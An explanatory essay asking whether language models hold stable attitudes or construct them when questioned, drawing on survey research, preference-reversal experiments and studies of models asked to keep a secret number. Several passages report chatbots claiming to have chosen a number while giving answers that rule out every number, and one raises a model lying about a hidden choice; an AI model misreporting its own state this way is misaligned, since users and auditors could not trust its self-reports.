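# Do language models hold stable attitudes or construct them during questioning?

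## How a language model answers a question about its values

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. They answer questions about politics, people, and right and wrong as readily as questions about chemistry. Researchers now ask models many such questions and often describe the results as the model's attitudes or values. An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably. Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, in people or in programs, so they infer them from answers and choices. For language models, it is unclear whether what they infer existed before the question or was produced by it.

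A small hiring example shows the difficulty. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gave a small chat model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a description of two applicants for a software engineering job. Candidate K has strong qualifications and a two-year gap in employment. Candidate L is equally qualified but has changed jobs five times in six years. Should Candidate L advance to the interview stage? Kang asked this once at the start of a conversation and once straight after the same question about Candidate K. The probability of a "Yes" for L was 0.56 lower the second time. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a fall of that size has to cross the halfway mark: "Yes" was the likelier answer when the question about L came first, and "No" was the likelier answer when it came second. Nothing about L had changed. (This is one pair of questions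 out of eighteen, on one model, so it is an illustration and no more.)

One explanation is that the model already had an evaluation of Candidate L before it was asked, and the question about K interfered with reading it out. That would be a stored attitude. The other is that the model had no evaluation of L until it was asked, and then assembled one from the wording, the job description and, the second time, K and the answer about K. That would be a constructed attitude. Psychologists have long argued over the same two possibilities in people.

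A single changed answer can't show whether a model stores an opinion or constructs it when asked, because a model can misreport a stored opinion. A model can also construct the same opinion every time if training has fixed how it combines the ingredients of its answer and those ingredients don't vary.

This question matters in practice to people who audit models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), for instance, asked OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves five, and collected 1,000 yes/no answers in each condition. An auditor who concludes from such answers that a model leans utilitarian is predicting how it will respond in conversations that nobody has run. If the model has a stored attitude, that prediction is reasonable, and asking more questions will average out the effects of wording and order. If the model constructs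 its answer each time, an average over fifty wordings describes only those fifty, and a new setting may bring in something that changes the answer.

Social scientists also use models as stand-ins for human respondents. They describe a person in the prompt and ask the model for that person's answer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated the votes and political attitudes of American and German respondents this way in *Survey Response Generation*. But a questionnaire has many questions, and if the model draws on each answer to produce the next, the simulated respondent's later answers depend partly on the order of the questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) argues for testing for order effects before anyone relies on simulated responses. The same problem could arise when a model grades essays one after another, or when any agent judges the consequences of its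 own earlier decisions.

### From text to probabilities

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's toy example, which has a vocabulary of four words, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" after the context "So long and thanks for".

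To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. Through this process, called sampling, the model's own words become part of the input for everything it writes afterwards.

A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the same four words, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always picks the top token, so the same context produces the same text every time. A model at temperature 0 will therefore look perfectly consistent when someone repeats a question, whether or not it holds a stable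 attitude.

Apart from the luck of the draw, an answer depends on two things, the weights and the context. The weights are the numbers inside the network. Training sets them, and a prompt leaves them alone; it changes only the context and the activity that the context causes in the network. If a model answers alike across many separate conversations that share no text, the cause has to be in the weights. That is a disposition in the weights. If an answer is peculiar to one conversation, the cause has to lie in that conversation or in the sampling. (Whether a conversation can also carry something unspoken, such as an opinion the model has settled on without writing it down, is a harder matter.)

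A language model processes a chat as one long text. The text usually opens with a system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's role and that the user normally doesn't see. The user's and assistant's turns follow, with markers showing where each begins. Researchers use the system prompt to specify how the model should answer a survey. In one version of Kang's experiment, the instruction was to give a one-word answer without explanation; in another, it was to answer as an average American adult would have in a particular year.

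Researchers can also write the assistant's turns themselves, and Armstrong's experiments depend on this. Armstrong gives the model a question such as "Is chess a sport?", fills in the answer, and then asks a second question about chess. The inserted answer is Yes in one conversation and No in the other. The two texts differ only in that token, so it must cause any difference in the second answer's probabilities.

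A model's answer also depends on its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, and it answers questions mainly because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, on pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one to the other, and on problems with checkable answers. A model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant is called instruction-tuned, and nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned. If a base model and its instruction-tuned version respond differently to the same pair of questions, the further training is responsible, which is why Armstrong included three base models together with their instruction-tuned versions.

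Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is sampled text, and it is part of the context when the model answers. A probability that a researcher measures after the reasoning therefore depends on that particular text, and a second run may produce different reasoning and a different probability. Ahnert and colleagues measured probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. Kang and Armstrong turned the reasoning off, so that the answer is the first thing the model writes. The text of the reasoning alone doesn't show whether the model constructed an attitude as it wrote or supplied reasons for an answer that its weights had already made almost certain.

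### Reading an attitude off a model

The most direct method is to look at the probabilities of the answer labels. Suppose a model has to answer Yes or No, and at the point where the answer should come its next-token distribution gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No", and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, such as the "I" of "I think". Drop the other tokens and rescale:

P(yes) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

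The odds of Yes against No are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(0.60 / 0.20) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Software usually reports log-probabilities, here −0.51 for "Yes" and −1.61 for "No", and the log-odds are the first minus the second. Zero means an even split, and a negative value means "No" is more likely. Kang works with P(yes) and Armstrong with log-odds. The two carry the same information, but near the ends of the scale an effect can look negligible in probability and large in log-odds. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as going from 0.50 to 0.91.

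This method goes back at least to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which converted the log-probabilities of the answer letters into probabilities, rescaled them to sum to 1, and treated the result as the model's opinion distribution. The method suited base models, which follow instructions poorly. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), researchers ranked the options by probability because these models often wrote uninterpretable text. An instruction-tuned model can answer directly, but its reply may begin with a word other than the label. Ahnert and colleagues tried two remedies: starting the model's reply with "My answer is", and blocking every token that doesn't belong to a valid option. They and Armstrong also add up the probabilities of a label's variants, such as "yes" and "Yes".

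Limited access to a model's probabilities is a harder problem to solve. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and read every probability. With closed models, researchers are limited to what the company's interface returns. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, and some newer models provide none. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted an error message indicating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Experiments that need exact probabilities therefore tend to use open-weight models, which are often much smaller than the leading ones.

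The substitute is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the same question many times in fresh conversations, discards invalid replies, and calculates each answer's share of the rest. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) gives the formula for this estimate. At temperature 1, and with no reasoning beforehand, the share of Yes among one-word answers approaches the P(yes) of the label method. Other temperatures change the share. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the 0.75 above would become 0.90 with no change in the model.

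The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of draws. If the true share is one half, the standard error is about 0.016 with 1,000 draws and about 0.22 with five, the number that *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used, at temperature 0.7. However many draws there are, they all come from one model. If 75% of them are Yes, that share comes from randomly sampling one respondent's answers, not from three in four people saying Yes, as it would in a poll. Kang warns against treating that spread as if it were disagreement in a population.

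A third option is to ask the model to state the distribution of its answers. In an example from the same 2025 work, the question is how much you trust vaccines, with four answers from "a lot" to "not at all", and the model writes a list such as [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05]. This takes little compute and works on any model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares it with label probabilities and with another variant, in which the model writes a sequence of answers as if it were drawing them at random.

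The stated numbers, though, are generated text, not the probabilities from which the program samples. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) distinguishes a single choice, which gives the option the model would pick, from a stated distribution, which expresses the model's beliefs about probabilities. A survey researcher may want the stated distribution, since a model can be well informed about how Americans divide on vaccines, but the distribution is rather indirect evidence of the model's own attitude.

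Free text constrains the model least. It answers in its own words, and a second step sorts the reply into categories. Ahnert and colleagues used the same model for both steps. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave short moral stories to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reply, including its own, asserted a given verdict, asserted its opposite, took both sides or took no position. They also asked for the same verdicts in tighter formats, down to a single letter, because an opening "yes" can mean different things depending on how the question is worded. Free text lets the model hedge or decline, but the judge can misread the reply.

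A forced-choice question asks a model to compare options instead of judging one thing. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) showed models two short situations and asked which was morally worse, allowing only a number as the answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, which is called counterbalancing, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Researchers can combine many choices over the same items into a ranking. But the format doesn't allow "neither" or "I have no view", so a model without any attitude to the two situations still has to name one, and its answer looks the same as a considered choice.

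## Stored and constructed attitudes in people

Political scientists and psychologists have argued about stored and constructed attitudes since the 1960s, because people's answers to surveys are surprisingly unstable. The American political scientist Philip Converse studied the answers of people who were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of them took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

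Gradual changes of mind don't explain why many people's answers changed. Such changes add up, so answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart, but a person's first answer predicted the third just as well as the second answer did. Converse concluded in 1964 that each issue divided the public into two main groups. One had firm opinions that never changed. The other had no meaningful opinion and, in the summary that Zaller and Feldman (1992) give in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, politely chose an option almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The two-group model almost perfectly fitted answers about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, but it fitted answers to the other questions less well.

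### A fixed attitude with noise around it

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) instead attributed the inconsistency in panel answers to vague questions. A person can have a settled view on foreign aid and still not know whether it amounts to "agree" or "strongly agree" with a loosely worded sentence. Achen estimated that this measurement error explained nearly all of the inconsistency.

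A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose each person's answer is a fixed attitude plus some noise, and the noise is new at every interview. Attitudes differ between people with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1.5. Two interviews have only the attitude in common, so the correlation between them is

r = 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40

That correlation is weak, although nobody in the example has changed their mind. Averaging four questions that measure the same attitude reduces the variance of the noise to 1.5 / 4 and raises the correlation to 1 / 1.375, or 0.73. With ten questions it reaches 0.87. In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this with real surveys and found stable opinions throughout the public, at least on broad areas of policy. So unstable answers don't prove that people lack an attitude.

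Zaller and Feldman report that noise typically makes up half or more of the variance in answers to attitude questions. The more recent *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* puts random error at 23% of the variance and valid variance at 76%. Neither estimate shows where the noise comes from, and Zaller and Feldman complain that "measurement error" is little more than another name for unexplained variance.

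Averaging a person's answers removes random noise whatever its source, so a stable average doesn't by itself show that the person has a stored attitude. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) make this point in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. A person who makes up a new answer at each interview, but leans slightly to one side, will also look stable once a researcher has averaged enough answers.

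Freeder and colleagues therefore looked at whose answers were unstable. If vague questions cause the noise, everyone's answers should be noisy. In a panel surveyed in 1972 and 1976, Americans gave their own positions on four economic questions and said where the presidential candidates stood on each. For the whole panel, the correlation between people's own positions in the two years averaged 0.43 for single questions and was 0.61 for all four combined. The combined correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly relative to each other on all four questions, but 0.36 among those who did so on none, even after averaging the four answers. From this and similar panels, Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20–40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues.

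I find it hard to explain that gap with vague questions alone.

Yet the 0.88 doesn't prove that people store their attitudes either. Freeder and colleagues allow that some people may make up an answer on the spot from the first thing that comes to mind, their party's position. Those answers will stay the same as long as the party's position does.

Two or four years is also a long time to wait before repeating a question. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) repeated questions within minutes. In its usual design, people chose between two candidates, each described by a list of attributes, and saw the same choice again after a few similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time. People don't seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

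Different kinds of population could produce a figure of 23%. If everyone leans towards one of two answers and gives it with probability p each time, the chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p), which is 23% when p is about 0.87. But if 54% of people always give the same answer and 46% pick one at random each time, half of the random group will change their answer, which is also 23% of the population. The second population is the one Converse described, and two interviews aren't enough to distinguish it from the first.

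Jenke and King reject both of the older explanations. Clearer wording did not significantly change instability in any of the four questions they tested. They also told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote in races for four offices on that information alone. The best strategy is to vote for A every time, but 45% didn't, and across eight versions of the experiment an average of about half didn't. Jenke and King conclude that people have preferences and that some randomness in acting on them is part of being human. Their evidence for randomness is persuasive, but it is less informative about whether people store attitudes, because nobody can have a stored attitude to a candidate a researcher has just invented. At most, people bring a stable way of weighing the candidate's attributes.

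### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman offer an account of where an unstable answer comes from. In a 1980 panel, only 45–55% of people gave the same answer to a question after six months, when about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman's explanation starts from "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. It has three parts:

- Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
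- They answer a question by averaging the considerations that are on their mind at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because the country faced an educational crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. On this account, the teacher needn't have changed any opinion, because different considerations came to mind each time.

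Suppose someone has seven considerations in favour of a policy and three against, and answers each interview based on one drawn at random. They will say yes 70% of the time and change their answer between two interviews 42% of the time. Over many interviews, the share of yes answers will settle at 70%. Only the mixture of considerations is fixed, but the answers look just like those produced by a fixed attitude with noise around it.

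The two accounts predict different results when something pushes the sampling in one direction. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans in one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should let American reporters in, which most people favoured, and 73% were then willing to admit the communist reporters. Random noise can't explain this difference, since it would cancel out across each half of the sample. Someone who believes attitudes are stored has to add a bias that depends on the previous question. The considerations model can explain the difference without that addition, because the first question brings fairness to mind.

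Zaller and Feldman also tried to observe the considerations directly by asking some people in a 1987 survey to say what came to mind before they answered. About three-quarters of these people showed some conflict or ambivalence on each issue. The balance of their remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.40, compared with about 0.70 for people who explained their thoughts after answering. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to errors in coding the answers, but people who have just given an answer may also be inclined to justify it.

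Jenke and King's results count against the version of the model in which answers are unstable mainly because different preceding questions bring different considerations to mind. Jenke and King put the same question immediately before the target question both times they asked it, so that people would have the same considerations in mind, and instability hardly fell. Preceding questions can clearly change answers, but they don't seem to cause most of the instability. The experiment doesn't rule out chance differences in what people recall as a cause.

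The psychologist Norbert Schwarz takes the idea further in *Attitude Construction* (2007), which treats attitudes in general as judgments that people form when they need them. Schwarz argues that many attitudes are still stable because people reach the same judgment whenever the inputs are similar, or when new inputs point the same way as the old ones. One more fact also makes little difference to someone who already has many consistent facts in mind. For example, if your neighbour has been kind to you a hundred times, you can judge afresh each morning whether you like her and reach the same answer every time.

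(Jenke and King gave one of their surveys to 1,500 respondents simulated by the language model Claude, and found much less instability than in people. By Schwarz's reasoning, that could mean only that the simulated respondents had very similar inputs each time.)

Schwarz's account also explains the direction of a context effect. People's judgment of something moves towards information they include in their picture of it (assimilation) and away from information they use as a standard of comparison (contrast). Thinking about a corrupt politician could therefore lower someone's opinion of politicians in general but raise their opinion of a particular politician who looks honest by comparison.

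Query theory adds that the order of people's thoughts matters. According to the theory, people value a thing by asking themselves a series of questions, and the answers to the first make it harder to recall answers to the second. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) used the theory to explain why people who have just received a mug typically want at least twice as much money for it as it is worth to people choosing between a mug and cash. Owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, while choosers think first of reasons to take the money. When the experimenters made people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap disappeared. This is some of the best evidence for construction, because changing a step in the proposed process changed the valuation.

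### Inconsistent rankings and consistent prices

If people have a stored ranking of two options, it shouldn't matter how a researcher asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the experiments that made many psychologists doubt this. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of them in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. Players considered two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
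|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. This is a preference reversal, in which the same person prefers one option when asked one way and the other option when asked another way.

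Noise around a stored ranking would produce reversals in both directions, but these went overwhelmingly in one direction. Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and don't adjust it down far enough. A price is also an amount of money, so asking for one draws attention to the money in the bet. When the experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

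Economists took this as a threat. In 1979, Grether and Plott set out to discredit the result by improving the incentives, controlling for order and even having economists run the sessions, but they still found the reversals. Later work traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of the $ bet, meaning that people set a price for the bet but preferred that amount of money when choosing between the two. This could mean that the choice reveals a stored preference and the price distorts it, but Slovic cautions that defining overpricing this way doesn't make the choice the true preference.

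Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number can influence how much people will pay for products while leaving their ranking of those products consistent. This is a bigger problem for consistency tests than preference reversals, which are inconsistent. The study showed students six products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

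The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number sets the general level of the prices, and people then keep their later prices in a sensible relation to the first. A researcher who saw one student's prices, and not the social security number, would find orderly preferences and could easily conclude that the student had brought them along. So orderly answers don't prove storage. (The size of the effect is uncertain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a related experiment, in which people set a price for listening to unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect of the starting number.)

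### Opinions on fictitious laws and reasons for other people's choices

In some experiments, researchers can be sure that no stored attitude exists. Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

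When Schuman and Presser asked about real bills that almost nobody had heard of, the answers weren't random. People guessed from the name what the bill might do and gave a reasonable response to their guess. Someone who thinks that a "monetary control" bill is meant to fight inflation can have a good reason to support it. That person may well have a stored attitude to inflation or to government, but can't have one to a bill they had never heard of.

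Choice blindness experiments start with a real choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than 26% of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

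Because a preference between two strangers' faces is trivial, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral attitudes. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with twelve statements about moral principles or current issues. They then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. When people went back over their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

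These experiments are strong evidence that people can give sincere, fluent reasons for an attitude they didn't express. They are weaker evidence on whether the original attitude was stored. Some people may have trusted the page in front of them over their own memory, or felt awkward about objecting. And 31% of participants in the moral experiment caught both reversals, which would be hard unless they had something to compare them against, though that may have been only a memory of their earlier rating.

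### The case for stored attitudes

Russell Fazio has the most developed theory of stored attitudes. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation. Encountering the object is enough to bring the evaluation to mind if the link is strong, but the person may have to work out an answer if it is weak. On this view, attitudes are stored to different degrees for different objects.

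Fazio and colleagues tested this in 1986 by measuring reaction times. Participants first judged objects, such as a cockroach, as good or bad as fast as they could, and the researchers took a quick judgment as the sign of a strong attitude. In a later task, participants saw the name of one of the objects and, about a third of a second later, an adjective that they had to classify as good or bad. When they had a strong attitude to the object, they were quicker to classify adjectives that matched that attitude. The second task didn't require them to evaluate the object and left them very little time to think about it. The result is what one would expect if the evaluation was already stored, although the first task may have made it easier to recall.

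Schwarz replies, first, that automatic evaluations also depend on context. In one experiment, people's automatic responses to the same Black faces were more negative when the background was a street scene than when it was a church. Second, people automatically evaluate objects they have never seen before, so they can't have stored attitudes toward them. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence that an attitude is stored. But the second reply doesn't address Fazio's claim that some attitudes come to mind more readily than others, which a theory of construction also has to explain.

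Strong attitudes raise a further difficulty for both sides. They resist persuasion better than weak ones, as the storage view predicts. But a 1992 review by Krosnick and Abelson found that the expectation that they would also resist the effects of question order and wording had "clearly been disconfirmed". Schwarz suggests that people are wary of someone else's arguments but mistake thoughts prompted by a questionnaire for their own. If so, an attitude can withstand open argument and still shift when an interviewer reorders two questions.

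Charles Plott, the economist who had tried to get rid of preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis (1996). It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, and that their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. Slovic reports some support for this, since two groups of researchers eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who lose money whenever they are inconsistent have good reason to become consistent, whether or not they had a ranking to discover. The students in the keyboard study were also consistent, even though their prices began with an arbitrary number.

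Itamar Simonson (2008) defends a different kind of stability. People can have what he calls inherent preferences for things they have never encountered, which stay dormant until they find the right product. For example, someone may love the first mango they ever taste. They had no stored evaluation of mangoes, but something about them already determined how they would react, without any influence from how a question was worded. Most experiments on construction compare options that are close in value, where a small influence can change the choice, so they can easily make preferences look more malleable than they are.

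Simonson's dormant preferences don't fit neatly on either side, because an old disposition produces the new evaluation of the mango. Much the same is true of Zaller and Feldman's fixed mixture of considerations. This is partly why Schwarz thinks no critical experiment can settle whether people "have" or "construct" attitudes, and why Jenke and King call the two accounts observationally equivalent. A storage theorist with enough freedom to add noise and bias can match any pattern of answers, and a construction theorist can do the same by choosing the inputs. Experiments can still rule out specific versions of either theory. For example, the casino players can't have read both their choices and their prices accurately from a single stored ranking.

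## What can persist in a language model between questions

Engineers know every place in a language model where something could carry over from one question to the next, whereas nobody can look inside a person to see what carries over. A simple request helps to tell these places apart. A user asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The chatbot says it has thought of one. A few questions later, the user asks for the number, and the chatbot answers "7".

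The 7 may have come from a disposition that training left in the model's weights. If so, the model would tend to say 7 in other conversations too.

It could also have come from the text, if the model had written "7" earlier, perhaps in reasoning the user couldn't see. A written commitment like this is limited to one conversation and lasts as long as the text stays in the context.

The model could instead have selected 7 when it wrote that it had chosen a number, and kept it in the network's activity without writing it anywhere. Researchers call such an unwritten variable a latent state. It would determine many later answers, such as whether the number is odd and whether it is more than 5. People usually imagine a stored attitude in much the same way, as something unspoken that is settled before the questions begin and available for any related question.

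### Adding up the chances of "yes"

If the model really has a number, its answers must obey a simple rule. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities that it chose each number from 1 to 10. They add up to 1, because it chose exactly one. An honest player says yes to "Is it i?" only when the number is i, so

P(yes to "Is it i?") = pᵢ

and over all ten questions

P(yes to "Is it 1?") + … + P(yes to "Is it 10?") = p₁ + … + p₁₀ = 1

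Each question has to go into a fresh copy of the conversation so that no answer can influence another. The ten probabilities add up to 1 if the model chose a number before hearing the question and answers truthfully. This holds even if the model favours some numbers. If it always picks 7, for example, the probability for 7 is 1 and the other nine are 0.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, measured this total for 17 models, with 200 conversations for each of the ten questions. For eleven of the models it was below 0.05. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and five others didn't say yes once in 2,000 conversations. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that any single guess is probably wrong, so "No" is the likelier reply to each one. (A model that had a number and lied about it would also total 0, and the rule can't exclude that.)

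A few models came close to 1. The total was 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B. But a model with no number at all would total exactly 1 if it said yes to every guess one time in ten. The GPT-4o version also lost its good score when Huang and colleagues changed how many numbers it could choose from:

| Numbers to choose from | Total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
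| 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.025 |
| 10 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

If a player had a number in mind, the rates of yes answers would add up to 1 in every row. With three numbers, this model answered yes to each about 73% of the time on average.

Even a model that passed at every size might not be holding anything. With ten numbers and a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations and to 6 in 20%. At temperature 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in 89.5%, and the total across all ten numbers was 0.985. A strong bias towards 7 is enough to explain that result. The model can arrive at 7 in each conversation when the question comes up, without carrying anything over from when it reported choosing a number.

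### Contradictions in longer games

Huang and colleagues also asked two models to think of an object and then answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They counted a contradiction when none of the 60 objects on their list fitted all of a model's answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

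Most of the contradictions that Huang and colleagues attribute to the model having no object in mind could instead be mistakes in comparing objects, which a model will make whether or not it has one in mind. In one control, they told GPT-4o what the object was at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, length and so on. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, after 88 questions on average.

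Those two models date from 2024, but a much newer system also failed at a game of this kind. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice, which they describe in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026). The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can list those that still fit everything the host has said.

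ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number in all five games, but in each one its answers had ruled out every possible number by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685. The researchers guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT named one in four of the games, each time contradicting most of its answers in that game. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten. Five games are too few to estimate a failure rate, and scoring errors may have contributed here too.

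Perfectly consistent answers wouldn't have shown that ChatGPT had a secret number either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has none. At each guess, this host randomly picks a number that fits its earlier answers, replies as if that were the secret number, and then discards it. It never contradicts itself, and in 300 simulated games the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as many as against an honest host with a fixed number. A guesser can't use the results of the games to tell which host is which.

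### The same text leads to the same state

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described a player like this in the game of twenty questions. On their account, a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without picking an object at the start, and each answer shrinks the set of objects it could still name. Some chat programs let the user check this by regenerating the reply in which the chatbot reveals its object. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well, whereas someone who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one again.

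Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's language model as holding many possible characters in superposition, by which they mean a probability distribution over all the characters who could have produced the conversation so far. The distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. On this view, the model resembles an improvising actor more than one who has studied a script, and it has no true self whose values the answers could reveal.

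That is a serious challenge to the idea of a stored attitude, though weaker than it first seems. Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on base models, but companies train their chatbots to play one friendly, helpful character, so the range of characters may be much narrower in a finished product. The characters may also agree with each other. If nearly all of them would condemn torture, the model will almost always condemn it, even if the character it plays varies.

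Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the point about regenerated replies on two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". Every run therefore contained the same text up to that point, and the same network computes the same activity from the same text. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. Because the runs were identical before the question, they could not have contained different secret choices.

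Both models reliably kept a choice once it was in the text. When the system prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let the models draw an option at random and added the result to the conversation. Their later answers favoured the drawn option in about 99% of cases.

These results change the interpretation of an earlier experiment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and then answer questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o gave a different number from its previous answer on 43% of turns. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's hidden goal had drifted.

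Shkolnikov replies that the model may have had no attitude that could drift. Each copy contained more text than the last, so the model was answering from a different context each time. When the experiment was repeated, the answers changed in much the same way if the model had only been told to choose, but almost never if the choice was written in the text. This is the better explanation, and it should worry anyone who asks a model for its opinion early and late in a long conversation, because two different answers may mean that the model changed its mind or, equally, that it had no opinion until someone asked.

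### Unwritten activity and private notes

A language model can, in one sense, retain information it hasn't written down. As it processes a text, it saves intermediate results for every token in a store called the key-value cache, and it draws on them when it produces later tokens. So a model could in principle work out a number while writing "DONE" and use that number several turns later.

There is evidence that models carry content they don't write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' internal activity on the tokens of that sentence represented the word, although the sentence didn't mention it. The representation was weaker but still present when researchers told the models *not* to think about the word.

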